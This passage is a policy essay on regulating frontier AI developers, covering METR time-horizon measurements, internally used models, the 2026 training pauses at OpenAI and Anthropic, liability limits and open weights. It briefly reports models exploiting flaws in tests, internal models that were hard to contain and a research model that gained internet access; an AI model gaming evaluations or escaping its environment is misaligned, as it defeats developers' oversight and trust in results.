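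Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety methods, because they have the models, the money and many of the leading researchers. This is mostly right, but outsiders contribute too. METR now runs its tests on Inspect, software that the UK AI Security Institute developed, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests conflict with the public's. Some developers now say so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial pressure can lead developers to undercut one another's safety standards, which increases the danger. Schuett and colleagues don't count this conflict in favour of either broad principles or detailed rules, because a company that would stretch a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. They also assume that frontier developers are rich enough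 to cope with legal uncertainty, which is even more plausible now than in 2024.

The remaining assumptions are that regulators know less than the companies and that they can still judge safety measures, which Schuett and colleagues think is much easier than designing them. The first assumption holds, since American agencies are still short of experts. It is less certain that officials can judge the measures well. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. An official deciding whether a model is safe enough would often face the same problem with less time.

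The assumptions have held up fairly well, but they support letting companies fill in the details only if somebody competent checks them. California has adopted the flexible part of the advice without much of the rest, since SB 53 doesn't require any official to decide whether a framework is good enough.

Some requirements may already be ready for fixed rules. Schuett and colleagues would prefer detailed rules if adequate safety measures existed and officials could write them down. Officials can't yet write such rules for making a very capable model trustworthy, but they could write them for keeping computer logs, reporting a break-in within three days, or cutting off internet access during a hacking test.

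### Speed

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

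At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks once a year. A company that wrote its framework for models with a 27-hour horizon could have models with a horizon of nearly seven working weeks by the next required review.

The same progress makes models harder to measure. In January 2026, METR already had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, according to the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Models also cheat on tests, and when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the test.

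The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours might then have a true horizon of 12 hours or 62, so a law that demanded extra safeguards above 24 hours would be hard to apply to it.

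Progress may be slower outside tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, and compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models came closer than older ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

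Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a likely explanation. It found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because a computer can also check whether a cyberattack has worked. Hacking is therefore probably one of the skills that improve fast. Checking whether a model's advice on growing a virus works takes weeks in a laboratory, so dangerous progress there may be slower but also harder to notice.

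Defenders of self-regulation reply that fixed rules would go out of date even faster than company frameworks. If Congress had made METR's 228 tasks of January 2026 the legally required safety test, the best models would probably have completed nearly all of them by the autumn, and the results would have been of little use for judging which model was more dangerous.

That is a good argument against putting test questions in a statute, but many rules don't depend on what a model can do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A law could require the same of every developer, and the rule would make as much sense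 for a model with a 270-hour horizon as for one with a 27-hour horizon.

### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A rule that applies at release doesn't cover such a model, but the model can still break out of its test environment, a spy can steal it, and the company can use it to build the next one.

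Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it to help build a better one, and releases only the better one in July. Officials who test models before release would see nothing until the summer. By then the January model might have written much of the code used to train its successor, including mistakes nobody at the company had noticed.

Lawmakers have only partly dealt with this. It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act applies to models used only internally, and California receives summaries of whatever internal assessments a company chooses to make. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, concedes that policymakers have little idea how far AI is already speeding up AI development. It proposes regular outside assessments that would cover powerful models in internal use. But it would require a government test only before a public release,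 and companies would have to report incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face breach came mainly from an unreleased research model, so after a similar breach a developer could argue that it did not have to report it.

Companies can reply that keeping a model in-house when its safety is in doubt is the careful choice, because it keeps the model away from criminals and gives researchers time to study it. If internal use required the same approval as a release, a company would have less reason to hold a model back. Some company rules also apply before release. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model.

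The reply is a good argument against treating every experiment as a release, since developers make and discard many versions of a model during training. But the public may still have an interest in what happens inside these companies. Hugging Face, for example, had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A law could apply once internal use becomes large, such as when more than 200 employees have access to a model or when it does more than a tenth of the company's programming. An inspector could check either figure in the company's computer records.

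### The pauses of 2026

Competition gives a developer a reason to avoid any safety measure that takes time. In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers wrote in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. 1,386 of them have signed it. Two of the leading companies still slowed down in the following months.

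Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each run before letting it resume. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and testing of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described that pause in a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the August measures a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

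Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

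These pauses suggest that companies can show restraint despite competition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

However, the companies did not have to stop selling their models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days after its last pause began. Anthropic has gone further by also holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but it still sells its existing models.

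How much time the delays gained also matters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so its staff can still look for better training methods and apply them when the run begins.

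Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait longer. Lifland estimated the effect of both periods, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability:

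| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay is longer than a single waiting period because the company waits again with each new model. It is still fairly short because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland calls his estimates highly uncertain, and he made the generous assumption that the 60- to 90-day wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

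The delay was meant partly to postpone dangerous capabilities, but mainly to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. If the company uses the six weeks to fix a security flaw that would have let a spy steal the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But outsiders have no agreed measure of whether the security and alignment work succeeded, and Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has done enough.

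The pauses also came from companies that were already worried, and one had just had a public scandal. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a less worried developer would do, or of what OpenAI and Anthropic would do if a competitor were about to overtake them.

### Harm that a fine cannot undo

Under monitored self-regulation, an authority can penalize a developer for breaking a commitment even if nobody gets hurt. California, for example, can seek a fine from a developer that skips a promised test. But when companies can release models without permission, the authority will discover some breaches only after they have caused damage, and some damage is too great for any company to pay for.

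In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the American legal scholar Steven Shavell compared making companies pay for harm after an accident with setting safety rules beforehand. He argued that liability works well when companies understand the risks better than officials do, but badly when they couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier developers know more than officials, but they could cause far more harm than they could pay for.

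Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $10 billion, the public would gain from it but the developer would save money by leaving it out. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the developer would already lose everything. An authority would have to require the safeguard before the release.

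Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a regulator held back a safe model that would have sped up medical research, some patients who might have lived would die, and nobody could identify them afterwards. This is a serious argument against stopping models on weak evidence, but it is weaker when the possible harm is a pandemic, because the benefits of a delayed model usually still arrive later, while a pandemic can't be reversed.

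Models with downloadable weights are especially hard to supervise. If a developer runs a model on its own computers and learns after release that the model gives useful advice about pathogens, it can block those questions the same day. The developer can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, because it can't see what users ask or install better safeguards on their computers. Users can also remove the original safeguards with further training.

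An authority therefore has to do its work on such a model before release, which is possible to some extent. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these fell short of its High level. Other developers could run the same test under an inspector's supervision. But the test covers only the methods and tools available at the time, and people can keep improving their copies for years.

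Supporters of open models point out that anyone can study them for flaws and that no single company controls who may use them. They can also argue that a national licence would not bind a foreign developer. Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months, and several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Supervising American companies may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only about a year. That year could still be very useful if governments used it to repair software or prepare vaccines.

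### Can self-regulation be enough?

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Brookings Institution), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, emphasises the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The argument for binding rules is strongest where a company gains from a risk that other people bear, because better information alone won't change the company's incentives. Lifland supports letting the government block both releases and internal training. He expects officials to make many disputed judgements, but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

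The Trump administration prefers voluntary schemes, and the Cato Institute's Londono sees promise in them. Both can now point out that in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and METR examined Anthropic from the inside, without a law requiring it. They can also repeat the older arguments that compulsion makes companies less cooperative and may lock a poor safety measure into law.

Voluntary schemes let the most careful developers show what is possible. The difficulty for this view is that a less careful developer can decline to take part or, as xAI did in 2025, quietly soften its promises.

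OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 falls between voluntary schemes and a power to block models. It would require safety frameworks, yearly independent audits and incident reports across the United States, with penalties for companies that failed to comply. It would also replace state laws on the same risks. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

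Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days to test a model, and on day 25 it found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer could publish the finding, explain why it disagreed, and release the model on day 31. If CAISI lacked the staff to finish the test, the developer could release the model without any finding. Publication would put considerable pressure on the company, and the public would learn far more than it does from today's secret federal testing. But OpenAI writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with letting the developer make the final decision on a release. Amodei's plan, which would let the government block a model, fits the principle better.

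Other critics think supervising continued development is the wrong aim. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Häggström took him to be suggesting a reduction from 90 km/h to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed his estimate of the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

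Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He believes companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

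Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety research will take. If it needs one extra year, American law might provide most of that time. If it needs ten, companies in other countries would overtake a slowed American industry long before the research was finished, and only an international agreement could help. Such an agreement would need inspectors too, since a government that had paused its own developers would want proof that nobody elsewhere was secretly training a larger model. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believe the world still lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.
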